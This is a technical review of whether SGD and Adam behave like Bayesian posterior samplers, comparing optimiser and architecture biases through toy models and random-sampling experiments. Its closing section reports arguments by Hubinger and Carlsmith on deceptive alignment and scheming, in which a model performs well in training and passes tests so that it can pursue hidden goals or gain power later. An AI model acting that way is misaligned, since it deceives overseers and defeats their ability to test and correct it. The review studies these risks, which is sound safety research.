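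| (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁⁴ | (0, 0) | 1/4, with m = 2 | 1/4, with m = 1 | Spread along the line w₁ = 0 |

In the first landscape, 10,000 runs started at random points between the two minimisers, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20. Within 500 steps, almost all had reached the more degenerate minimiser, which is also where the posterior concentrates as data accumulate. The distribution of the runs still differed from the posterior in its exact shape.

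In the third landscape, no run left the less degenerate minimiser during the experiment. The more degenerate one attracted more runs only because its basin was wider and more of them started there.

The second and fourth landscapes each have a line of minimisers, $w_1 = 0$, with the most degenerate point at the origin. In the fourth, 1,000 runs started at random points on the line, again with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20. After 5,000 steps the runs were still spread along the line, although no barrier separated them from the origin.

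Gradient noise causes this. At a minimiser of this model, the noise is proportional to the slope of $Q$, and its covariance is proportional to the Hessian. On the line in the second landscape, $Q$ has a slope in the $w_1$ direction, so noise keeps pushing the weights off the line, and the gradient then moves them slightly closer to the origin. In the fourth landscape, $Q$ has no slope anywhere on the line, so there is no noise there and the weights stay where they are.

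SGD runs therefore accumulate where the noise disappears. In the first landscape, this happens to be at the most degenerate minimiser. In the third landscape, the noise disappears at both minimisers, and runs can stay at either.

In the first landscape, runs may have left the sharper minimiser largely because their steps were too big for it, and this possibility weakens the comparison with the posterior. The curvature at that minimiser is 168 or 336, depending on whether the training loss includes a factor of one half, and the stability limit $2/\eta$ is 200. Overly large steps would also fit the post's finding that sharpness and learning rate strongly affected how quickly runs escaped, while batch size had little effect.

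In the fourth landscape, the origin and the rest of the line have the same $\lambda$ and differ only in multiplicity. The posterior's density along the line falls off like $1/|w_2|$ outside a small region around the origin, so the posterior concentrates near the origin only logarithmically as data accumulate. The posterior still differs from SGD's distribution, but this landscape is a weaker test than the third.

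### A posterior limited by what SGD can reach

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) tried to derive a connection with the posterior that also holds at degenerate minimisers. They compared late training to a particle diffusing through a porous material whose pores are regions of low loss. Narrow passages and dead ends slow the particle down, so it can't reach every pore in a reasonable time.

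Their theory combines $\lambda$, which measures how much low-loss volume exists near the weights, with the spectral dimension $d_s$, which measures how fast SGD spreads through that volume. For a chosen length scale $\xi$, these give an effective diffusion coefficient $D$, and the local steady state is

$$p(w) \propto e^{-\gamma L(w)/D}, \qquad D = \xi^{\,2 - 2\lambda/d_s}$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. If $L$ is the log loss, this has the form of a tempered posterior, apart from the prior. The temperature depends on how easily SGD can move through the region.

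The derivation assumes that a steady state exists, that $\lambda$ is constant within the region, and that $d_s$ stays constant over time. It also requires large batches and a small learning rate, so that one number can describe the strength of diffusion in all directions.

That last step is doubtful. The proof assumes that the noise is proportional to the Hessian and shows that the difference between this noise and noise that is equal in all directions becomes small as the learning rate falls or the batch grows. But the noise as a whole shrinks too, so the relative difference between directions remains. In the quadratic basin with noise proportional to curvature, SGD's variances stay equal however small $\eta$ is, while the posterior's differ by a factor of 100.

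To test the steady state, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 500 small networks from different starting weights to separate two interleaved half-moons of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share with its share under an approximate posterior. SGD overrepresented one cluster. After the correction for temperature, with $\xi = 0.5$, the two distributions nearly agreed, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because they chose $\xi$ by comparing predicted and observed distributions and started the posterior sampler from SGD's best solutions.

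Other tests measured how far the weights move during training. In ordinary diffusion, ten times as many steps take a particle about 3.2 times as far. During continued training of a one-million-parameter language model on simple stories, the fitted exponent implied a factor of only 2.1. For a fine-tuned ResNet-18, the factor was about 1.01, so the weights had almost stopped moving. The theory's displacement formula fitted the curves well for several language and image models. These results support the claim that the weights diffuse slowly, but they don't show that the weights follow a posterior.

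### The long-run distribution over separate minimisers

The quadratic calculation covers one basin, and the porous-medium theory describes a local steady state. *What is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) studies how often SGD visits different basins if it runs for long enough. It uses large deviations theory, which estimates the probability of rare events, such as a long series of noisy steps that carries the weights uphill.

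For small step sizes, the long-run probability of being near the $i$-th connected set of critical points is approximately proportional to $e^{-E_i/\eta}$, where the step size $\eta$ acts as the temperature. The energy $E_i$ depends on both the loss and the noise, so the set with the lowest energy need not contain the global minimum of the loss.

A one-dimensional example shows why. For Gaussian noise with variance $C(x)$, the energy is

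$$E(x) = 2\int \frac{L'(x)}{C(x)}\, dx$$

Suppose the left valley has minimum loss 0.01, the right valley has minimum loss 0, and the barrier between them reaches 0.02. The noise variance is 0.1 on the left and 1 on the right. The energy needed to climb out is then $2 \times 0.01/0.1 = 0.2$ for the left valley and only $2 \times 0.02/1 = 0.04$ for the right. With $\eta = 0.01$, SGD spends roughly $e^{16}$, or nine million, times as long in the left valley as in the right, although the loss is higher there. A posterior with enough data would concentrate in the right valley.

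Azizian and colleagues tested the theory on a standard two-dimensional function with four minima. They ran SGD 1,000 times for 20,000 steps each, with a learning rate of 0.01, and the distribution of end points resembled the predicted one. The theorem assumes a smooth loss that grows without limit far from the origin, critical points that form finitely many connected sets, noise without heavy tails, and some noise in every direction at every point.

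The assumption of noise everywhere excludes networks that fit their data exactly and landscapes where SGD gets stuck. *SGD can converge to local maxima* studies toy cases where minibatch noise leads to results that no posterior would predict. Suppose half of the minibatches have curvature 15 at a point and half have curvature −16, and every minibatch has zero gradient there. The average curvature is negative, so the point is a local maximum. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.05$, a step on the first kind of minibatch multiplies the distance to the maximum by 0.25, and a step on the second multiplies it by 1.8. One step of each multiplies the distance by 0.45, so SGD converges to the maximum.

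The theorem also treats a connected valley of minimisers as a single set, so it doesn't determine where in the valley SGD will be. SGD can take a very long time to reach its long-run distribution. In the two-valley example, leaving the left valley takes on the order of $e^{20}$ steps, or about 500 million. Training of large language models usually stops before convergence, so a long-run distribution may describe them poorly.

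Individual training runs can keep circulating even after the overall distribution of weights has stopped changing. Suppose noise tends to push two weights in the same direction by the same amount, but the loss has much higher curvature along the first. After each push, the first weight returns quickly and the second slowly, so the path forms a loop. Pushes in the opposite direction produce loops that rotate the same way. Langevin noise in a fixed landscape doesn't cause such circulation. Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that label noise could produce a circulating steady state, which their theory doesn't cover.

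### The dispute over whether SGD is drawn to singular points

The forum post *My impression of singular learning theory* expresses doubt that the theory adds much to the simpler idea that functions are more likely to be learned if more parameter settings compute them. In the comments, one reader accepted that SGD might favour broad basins but saw no mechanism that would attract it to singular points, where several such basins intersect.

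Another commenter gave an example that amounts to Model B with a target of 0. The loss is then $(uv)^2/2$, and its minimisers form two lines, $u = 0$ and $v = 0$, that cross at the origin. With enough data, a posterior concentrates at the origin. Without label noise, gradient flow keeps $u^2 - v^2$ constant, so it normally ends on one of the lines away from the origin.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, describes a mechanism that works for Langevin noise. It pushes the weights in every direction, but steep gradients keep them close to the set of zero-loss solutions. There is more low-loss volume near a singular point, so the random movement carries the weights towards it on average. For the loss $x_1^{2k_1}x_2^{2k_2}$ and a start on the line $x_2 = 0$, the movement along that line is approximately

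$$dx_1 = -\frac{k_1}{k_2}\,\frac{1}{x_1}\, dt + \sqrt 2\, dB_t$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion. The pull towards the crossing grows without limit as $x_1$ gets close to zero. If $k_1 = k_2$, as in the Model B example, the weights reach the crossing and stay there. If $k_1 > k_2$, they reach the other line, which has the lower $\lambda$, and from then on move along it.

Larsson derives the candidate limit of this movement for very strong gradients but does not prove that the process converges to it. The results also require a smooth (analytic) loss, which excludes ReLU networks, and equal noise in all directions. They do not cover noise proportional to the Hessian, which is the case closest to SGD.

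SGD can reach singular points in other ways. In Model B with a target of 0, label noise halves $u^2 - v^2$ about every 280 steps at the settings used earlier, so the weights move towards the crossing. Stochastic collapse, described by Chen and colleagues, also leads to degenerate solutions, because many weights in a network with duplicate or inactive neurons can change without affecting its output. These mechanisms are counterexamples to the objection that nothing could attract SGD to singular points, but each depends on the noise, and the experiments on degenerate landscapes show that the attraction can fail.

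A drift towards flatter solutions is also different from a drift towards lower $\lambda$. When Model A's weights are squares, $w_1 = a_1^2$ and $w_2 = a_2^2$, its minimisers form an ellipse on which $\lambda$ is 1/2 everywhere. With a uniform prior, the posterior stays spread around the ellipse, and its density is only about 1.4 times higher at the flattest points than at the sharpest. SGD with label noise drifts to the flattest points, where the model predicts 1 on the input $(0, 1)$, while the posterior also includes solutions that predict 0 there.

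Commenters on the forum post also questioned whether it matters which minimiser SGD reaches in examples like Model B, where all the minimisers compute the same function. One reply was that it could matter when training stops early, because small errors in the weights change the function less near the crossing. More generally, SGD could match a posterior over functions even if it doesn't match one over parameters.

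### What is known about Adam

There is no comparable derivation of a posterior-like steady state for Adam. The closest result is Mandt and colleagues' analysis of using a separate step size for each parameter. They found that the steady state best matches the posterior when each step size is inversely proportional to the variance of that parameter's gradient noise. Near a minimiser, Adam instead divides each parameter's step by approximately the square root of that variance.

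We can apply this to the quadratic basin if the curved directions line up with the parameters and Adam's running averages are steady. The long-run variance of parameter $i$ is then $\eta\sqrt{C_i}/(2h_i)$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and noise proportional to curvature, the variance is 0.0016 at curvature 10 and 0.016 at curvature 0.1. These differ by a factor of 10, whereas the posterior's variances differ by a factor of 100 and SGD's are equal, so Adam is closer to the posterior than SGD is but still doesn't match it.

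Balsubramani gives an exact Bayesian description of single optimiser steps, including those of adaptive methods. If we place a Gaussian around the current weights and reweight it using the current gradient, its new centre is exactly the weights that the optimiser's step produces. The optimiser's rescaling of the gradient sets the shape of the Gaussian. This result holds for any sequence of gradients and doesn't imply that trained networks are distributed according to the posterior given the training data.

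Hennick and De Baerdemacker say their theory is incomplete for Adam, because Adam's spectral dimension can change during training. In their experiments on handwritten digits, averaged over many settings, Adam's solutions had a lower estimated $\lambda$ than SGD's (3.1 against 12.5) but also lower test accuracy (90.4 against 94.1 per cent). The estimates of $\lambda$ varied widely between runs. Under Adam, test accuracy was more strongly related to the spectral dimension than to $\lambda$.

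AdamW can differ from a posterior even more. In Model A, its weight decay eventually brings every run to $(1/3, 1/3)$, while the posterior stays spread along the line of solutions.

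## Architecture or optimiser: what random sampling of networks shows

SGD could learn each function about as often as sampling from a posterior would, even if it does not sample parameters from that posterior. Most of a network's inductive bias would then come from its architecture, which determines how many weight settings compute each function. Researchers test this by drawing weights at random, keeping only the networks that fit the training data, and comparing them with trained networks.

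### The volume hypothesis

In *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues use the term "volume hypothesis" for the idea that, among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well fill far more of parameter space than those that generalise badly. If so, almost any method that finds a fit will probably find one that generalises well.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) separates two forms of the hypothesis. The strong form is that training samples weights from the Bayesian posterior. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, partly because uneven minibatch noise distorts the distribution within a basin. The weaker form, which concerns only whole basins, is that the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the probability that random initial weights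 fall in the basin around it.

They also give a formula for comparing two regions $A$ and $B$ of low training loss. Let $\mu_0(A)$ be the probability that random initial weights fall in $A$, $P(A)$ the probability that training ends there, and $r(A) = P(A)/\mu_0(A)$. Then

$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \log \frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)} + \log \frac{r(A)}{r(B)}$$

The first term on the right is the effect of volume and the second is the effect of training. Under the strong form, the second term is zero whenever the two regions fit the data equally well. Scherlis and Belrose also suggest a weaker claim, that the volume term is larger.

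We can calculate both effects if we use Model A as a classifier, with $(2, 1)$ as a positive training example. Half of the weights drawn from a symmetric Gaussian fit this example, and 65 per cent of those also classify the new input $(0, 1)$ as positive. Under gradient descent on the logistic loss, the weights converge to the direction $(2, 1)$ from any starting point, so gradient descent always classifies $(0, 1)$ as positive. If that label is correct, gradient descent is 35 percentage points more accurate than random sampling. If the correct label is negative, gradient descent is always wrong, while random sampling is right 35 per cent of the time.

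### The simplicity bias of random networks

An architecture can favour some functions before any training. Model B, $f(x) = uvx$, can express the same functions as the one-weight model $f(x) = wx$. But if we draw every weight from a standard Gaussian, Model B computes a nearly flat function, with a slope between −0.1 and 0.1, in 22 per cent of draws, compared with 8 per cent for the one-weight model. This is because the product $uv$ is small whenever either weight is small enough.

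Larger networks have a much stronger bias towards simple functions, meaning those with a short description. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) proposed that this bias is why networks generalise. In its experiments on Boolean functions, two variants of SGD found individual functions about as often as approximate Bayesian sampling did.

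*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) recounts an argument for why random sampling with such a bias can generalise. Suppose a random network has a one-in-a-million chance of computing the correct function. We then expect to need at most about a million guesses to find a network that fits the training data. A function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs has a chance of $0.9^{200}$, or about $7 \times 10^{-10}$, of fitting 200 training examples. Fewer than one search in a thousand would therefore end with a function that bad.

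The argument works only if the correct function is simple enough for random networks to compute it reasonably often. If a simple but wrong function also fits the data, the same bias favours it. Pakman and colleagues note that whether a solution generalises well depends on which function is correct, and the training set does not determine that. They therefore regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias rather than a separate explanation.

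### Comparing SGD with Bayesian sampling over functions

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made the comparison on real images in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell handwritten even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. They repeated this a million times from different random weights, stopping each run once the network classified every training image correctly. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, so there were about $10^{30}$ possible functions.

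They also needed the probability of each function among random networks that fit the training data. Drawing such networks directly would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches infinitely wide random networks exactly.

The two distributions were close. In both, the same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability, and SGD's probability for each function was usually within a factor of ten of the Bayesian probability. The average test error was 1.88 per cent with SGD and 1.61 per cent with Bayesian sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for Adam and other adaptive optimisers, and for convolutional networks and an LSTM. They conclude that the architecture is the main reason networks generalise and that the optimiser has a second-order effect.

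A second-order effect can still matter in practice. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent.

Mingard and colleagues suggest that SGD matches Bayesian sampling because the volumes of parameter space that produce different functions vary by so many orders of magnitude that the optimiser's biases hardly matter. If so, the match should get worse when the volumes are more equal. They tested this by randomising a fifth of the training labels, which weakened the bias towards functions with low error. The average error was then 13.4 per cent for trained networks and 5.8 per cent for Bayesian sampling. Functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3 per cent of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3 per cent of the trained networks.

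Relying on the Gaussian process is another weakness. Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that it requires infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks.

### Guess and check

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang and colleagues avoided this approximation with a method they call guess and check. They drew weights uniformly between −1 and 1 until a network classified every training image correctly. If a random network labelled each image by coin flip, fitting 16 images would take about 65,000 guesses and fitting 32 about four billion. The experiments therefore used only 2 to 32 training images from two classes.

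The network was a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters. Some settings of those parameters fit the training images but misclassify all 10,000 test images. Even so, the settings found by random guessing did about as well on the test images as those found by SGD.

However, Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training loss, after normalising the weights of each layer. They acknowledge that SGD would otherwise do "much much better", because most guessed networks have higher losses. On larger datasets, they also tested gradient-free searches that improve the weights step by step. These searches generalised about as well as SGD, but they don't sample by volume, so the results don't directly support the hypothesis.

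Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 LeNet models per method, trained on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for guess and check. SGD reached 96.3 per cent with the standard Kaiming initialisation, which scales each layer's weights according to the layer's size. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change which class the network predicts.

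Large initial weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradient is then tiny and SGD almost stops, leaving some images close to the decision boundary. In another test, Peleg and Hein started SGD from randomly sampled networks that already fitted the data, and almost all of them improved. This is strong evidence that gradient training itself adds a useful bias when data are scarce.

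They also varied the network's width and depth. Making it wider improved SGD's accuracy but barely changed that of guess and check, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Making it deeper lowered the accuracy of guess and check, while SGD's accuracy either fell or stayed the same. They attribute this harm to the architecture, at least for such small datasets.

### Counting networks by test accuracy

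Guessing is impractical for larger datasets, but researchers can borrow methods that physicists use to count the states of a system at each energy. Zhang's *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one of these methods to a small network that had to separate points on a spiral. Typical networks that fitted the data had very high test accuracy, and accuracy increased with depth in this experiment.

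*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to four tasks. They estimated how much of parameter space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the most common networks often did at least as well on test data as those trained with SGD. This supports the volume hypothesis, although the advantage over SGD was smaller in wider networks. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports a larger advantage in grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. In this setting, gradient-based optimisers can get trapped in solutions that generalise badly.

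Pakman and colleagues tried to reconcile these results with those of Peleg and Hein, who had used much smaller datasets. They used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite. Let $g(A, Q)$ be the number of networks with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, estimates $g$ by a random walk through the possible weights. At each step the program proposes flipping a few weights, which would change the accuracies to $A'$ and $Q'$, and accepts the change with probability

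$$\min\left(1, \frac{g(A, Q)}{g(A', Q')}\right)$$

So the walk is less likely to move to common combinations of accuracies than to rare ones. Since $g$ is unknown, the program starts with the same estimate for every combination. At each step it multiplies the estimate for the current combination by a factor $f > 1$, which makes the walk less likely to return to that combination. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, the program replaces $f$ with its square root and repeats the process. When $f$ is almost 1, the estimates give the relative number of networks with each combination.

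The base model had one convolutional layer and 75,958 parameters. Pakman and colleagues trained it and two larger models on 30, 300 or 600 images from ten classes, and their longest count of networks took 645 hours. Among networks that fit all the training images, so few have a test accuracy far from the most common value that random sampling would almost always give a network close to it.

With 30 examples of handwritten digits (MNIST), the base model reached 28.5 per cent accuracy under random sampling and 58.7 per cent under full-batch gradient training. With 600 examples, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 per cent. The table gives full-batch training's lead over random sampling in percentage points. Fashion-MNIST consists of images of clothing.

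| Data and model | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The lead was smaller with 600 examples than with 30 in every case, though for the deeper model on MNIST it rose again between 300 and 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data increase.

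Part of this narrowing would happen with almost any two learning methods, because more data rule out more wrong classifiers. If we give the Model A classifier a second positive example, $(1, 2)$, the share of random fits that classify $(0, 1)$ as positive rises from 65 to 81 per cent, while gradient descent stays at 100 per cent. The trend also depends on how we measure the lead. With 30 MNIST examples, the base model made 1.7 times as many test errors under random sampling as under full-batch training, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

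The experiment's "gradient training" combines Adam with a method for training binary weights, so it doesn't isolate the bias of plain SGD. Minibatch noise doesn't seem to explain gradient training's lead over random sampling, because full-batch training beat minibatch training in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

Besides dataset size, a difference in how the earlier studies selected networks may explain some of their disagreement. Yang and colleagues selected networks with low training loss, whereas Peleg and Hein accepted any network that classified the training data correctly. This difference could matter because Chiang and colleagues had found that guessed networks with lower normalised loss generalise better.

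### The volume around a trained network

None of these methods can count the possible weights of a language model. Scherlis and Belrose instead estimate the volume of the region of weight space around one trained network where behaviour stays nearly the same. They measure the change in behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered networks' predictions, averaged over a set of inputs, and usually set the limit at 0.01 nats.

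Their program starts at the trained weights, picks a random direction, and searches along it for the distance $r$ at which the divergence reaches the limit. In $n$ dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^n$ over all directions. To turn this volume into a probability, they weight each point by its density under the Gaussian distribution used to initialise the weights.

The main difficulty is that a few long directions dominate the average. Even for an ellipse with half-axes of 1 and 100, the average of $r^2$ over all directions is 100, but $r^2$ is 2 or less in half of them. With millions of dimensions, a random sample of directions almost always misses the longest ones and so greatly underestimates the volume. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by using Adam's running averages of squared gradients to find flatter directions, sampling those more often, and then correcting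 for the uneven sampling. The result is still effectively a lower bound, since the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of $10^m$ or more is at most $10^{-m}$.

For the 31-million-parameter Pythia model, they estimate that random initial weights would match the trained model's behaviour with probability

$$\frac{1}{10^{360{,}000{,}000}}$$

This is about twelve factors of ten per parameter. The figure covers only the region around one setting of the weights, and equivalent settings elsewhere, such as those with reordered neurons, would add to the total. We also can't tell from it whether training favours large volumes, because that would require comparing the volumes of different solutions with how often training finds them.

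Scherlis and Belrose trained one image network normally and "poisoned" another by training it to do badly on a separate set of images while fitting the training data. The poisoned network generalised worse and had a smaller estimated volume in parameter space. This fits the idea that solutions which generalise badly take up less of that space, but the two networks had different training objectives, so the comparison doesn't establish how often ordinary training would find each solution.

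Scherlis and Belrose also suggest why adaptive optimisers such as Adam often generalise worse than SGD. They regard these optimisers as approximations to natural gradient descent, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the network's function instead of its weights. Simple functions have an advantage because they take up more of weight space, and an optimiser that partly corrects for this would reduce that advantage. They didn't test this explanation. It would fit Vasudeva and colleagues' finding that networks trained with Adam rely less on the simplest feature, but Mingard and colleagues found that Adam, too, roughly matches Bayesian sampling.

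Random sampling is more practical once a language model has been pretrained. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small Gaussian perturbations to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. A greater share of perturbations improved the score on a given task in larger models. They then drew thousands of perturbations, kept the best 50 and combined the resulting models' answers by vote. In most of their tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, this matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods for the same training compute, though part of the gain came from better formatting of the answers.

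This suggests that several methods can reach similar scores after pretraining. It is weaker evidence about pretraining itself, because the samples were drawn around weights that gradient descent had already found. The perturbed models also differed from one another, and those that improved most on one task tended to get worse on others.

### Limits of average test accuracy

Most of these experiments compare average accuracy on test data similar to the training data, so they provide little evidence about rare behaviour or unfamiliar inputs. Mingard and colleagues, for example, distinguished functions by their labels on 100 images. If a network behaves differently on one input in 10,000, a random set of 100 images has only a 1 per cent chance of including such an input. Pakman and colleagues grouped networks by test accuracy, so two networks in the same group could make entirely different mistakes.

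Networks with equal accuracy can also respond differently to further training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks sampled according to volume with networks trained by AdamW, all of which had learned to generalise on modular arithmetic. After both had memorised new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75 per cent.

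## The argument that optimiser bias matters for safety

The safety case for studying optimisers has five premises:

1. Training data leave a model's behaviour in new situations open.
2. Some models that fit the data are unsafe in ways that tests may miss.
3. The optimiser and its randomness help determine which of the fitting models training produces.
4. Their influence extends to behaviour that matters for safety, such as honesty.
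5. Knowing the distribution of trained parameters would let developers forecast or steer that behaviour in ways that testing finished models does not.

The evidence is stronger for the earlier premises than for the later ones.

### Premise 1: training data leave behaviour open

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) starts its case for studying inductive bias from the premise that a training set fixes a model's behaviour only on the inputs it contains. Infinitely many functions agree on those inputs but differ on others. Since users will give the model unfamiliar inputs, AISI argues that "these biases, rather than the empirical loss, govern how the model will act".

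*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) gives a simple example. A network learns to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. When tested on the same shapes with the colours swapped, it still classifies by colour. Classifying by shape would have fit the training data equally well, so the preference for colour must come from inductive bias.

More data can often remove an ambiguity like this. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) points out that countless strange rules would also have fitted the extra episodes, but the agent learned the intended one. But developers must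 notice the ambiguity first, which is harder for a general-purpose model than for a game with one coin.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that training could go wrong even if the data singled out the intended behaviour. They imagine an aligned but complex solution and a misaligned, simple one with a slightly higher loss. The simple solution has a lower learning coefficient, so a Bayesian posterior can favour it until there are enough examples for its higher loss to outweigh this advantage. If the learning coefficients differ by 100 and the losses by 0.0001, that takes about 17 million examples.

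This claim is about posteriors, and SGD often doesn't sample from one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge the difference but cite an experiment in which small transformers behaved similarly, approaching a simpler solution first and a more complex one later. The simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one memorised the training tasks. A preference for simplicity is therefore dangerous only if the misaligned solution is the simpler one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think it could be, because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a rule of thumb that ignores them may still fit most of the training data.

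### Premise 2: unsafe models can pass tests

The extreme case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because doing so serves a different aim that it would pursue later. Hubinger explains it with the researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of a child who inherits a company and must hire someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, some only want to please the child, and some want control of the company for their own purposes. The last group, the schemers, have every reason to do well in the interview.

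Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, argues that to scheme, a model would have to understand that it is in training, have goals that extend beyond the current training episode, and expect good performance now to bring it power later. Such a model would pass ordinary tests because passing them would serve its goals. Carlsmith adds that a model that cares only about reward in the current episode may also fake good behaviour to get it.

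Some networks fit their training data and fail elsewhere. Belrose and Pope point to "poisoned" image classifiers, like the one Scherlis and Belrose trained. In one case, a poisoned network had weights close to those of an ordinary network with 98.5 per cent test accuracy, but did about as well as chance on test images. Ordinary training did not produce these networks, so their existence is weak evidence of how often such failures occur in practice.

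Belrose and Pope also cite evidence that performance on familiar data usually predicts performance on fairly different data. This is a good reason to trust tests of average ability, but a model could have high average accuracy and still misbehave in the few situations where misbehaviour would be advantageous. The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained had nearly equal scores on the standard test but differed widely on one kind of unfamiliar sentence.

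Testers can create situations where misbehaviour only seems to benefit the model. Hubinger expects these tests to expose some early deceptive models, but to work less well as models get better at recognising them. He also doubts that retraining a model that fails such a test would make it safe. Gradient descent could remove the hidden aim, or it could make the model more cautious about when to act on it. Hubinger expects the second because it requires a smaller change. His pessimism about tests therefore depends partly on the assumption that the optimiser favours smaller changes.

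### Premise 3: the optimiser and its randomness affect the outcome

In Model A, gradient descent and Adam learn different functions from the same starting point. In real networks, experiments on financial forecasting and misleading shortcuts found differences between optimisers, and many experiments found differences between seeds. The main objection is the volume hypothesis, which implies that the details of the update rule hardly matter.

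Carlsmith makes this dispute clearer by separating three questions:

- Would the same training process give an importantly different model from a different random start?
- Would a slightly different training process do so?
- Does it matter that SGD has to build a model step by step, instead of jumping straight to a finished one?

Bayesian sampling also produces a different network each time, so Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD roughly matches it is compatible with the differences McCoy and colleagues found between random seeds. If that match held for large language models, chance would still affect which model a developer gets, but switching from SGD to Adam would barely change the odds.

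Carlsmith guesses that the step-by-step process matters. He compares it to evolution, which may never have produced wheeled animals because it couldn't reach them through a series of useful intermediate forms. He also cites evidence that the order in which a model learns tasks can affect its final performance. He considers Mingard and colleagues' results weak evidence against this view. They concern small networks and average behaviour, so they leave open whether the order of learning affects a large model's goals.

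### Hubinger's two cases for expecting deception

Researchers have tried to work out from the training process how likely deceptive alignment is. Hubinger says that the inductive biases of machine learning are poorly understood, so he makes his argument twice, once assuming high path dependence and once assuming low. In both cases he assumes that training is demanding enough that any successful model fully understands what its developers want. He then compares three kinds of model. An internally aligned model has the developers' aim as its own. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what they want and do it. A deceptively aligned model has some other aim and behaves well for strategic reasons.

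With high path dependence, the result depends on which sequence of small changes lowers the loss fastest. Hubinger imagines a model that starts with proxies, rough goals that usually lead to the right behaviour, such as going right in CoinRun. As it learns more about the world, its knowledge of what the developers want becomes more accurate than its proxies. Gradient descent can then improve performance in one of three ways:

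- It can correct the proxies until they are perfect. This takes many steps with diminishing returns, and it has to finish before the model understands the training process.
- It can replace the proxies with an aim that refers to what the developers want. The reference has to be exactly right, and this also takes many corrections. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple reference to its mother, but it is wrong if the first thing is a human.
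- It can make the proxies long-term. The model now has a reason to do whatever training rewards, so that it can pursue its own goal later.

Hubinger thinks the last change is the shortest and brings the largest immediate improvement. It is also stable, because once the model behaves well for strategic reasons, changing its final goal no longer improves performance.

Carlsmith questions this stability. If many final goals produce the same behaviour in training, other influences such as regularisation could move the model from one to another. Model A has the same structure, since every point on its line of solutions fits equally well. Plain gradient descent stops when it reaches the line, but AdamW keeps moving along it. The optimiser could therefore affect whether a hidden goal survives training.

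In the low path dependence case, Hubinger assumes that training finds the same solution whatever route it takes, and that this solution is simple, meaning it has a short description. All three kinds of model need the same world knowledge and planning ability, so they differ mainly in how long it takes to describe their goals. The developers' aim may be complicated, but a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one.

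A bias towards less computation would favour the other two models, because a deceptive model must also work out that it should play along with training. Hubinger thinks this bias is too weak to prevent deception and that strengthening it would make models worse. He cites evidence from translation models, where the smallest networks able to fit the training data performed worst on test data. He concludes that deception is the likely outcome in both cases, but he calls the argument a simplified story and says training has other biases that he cannot analyse.

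### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25 per cent that a model would scheme, meaning that it would perform well in training largely to gain power later for itself or other AI systems. The estimate is for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than humans, and was trained with standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks.

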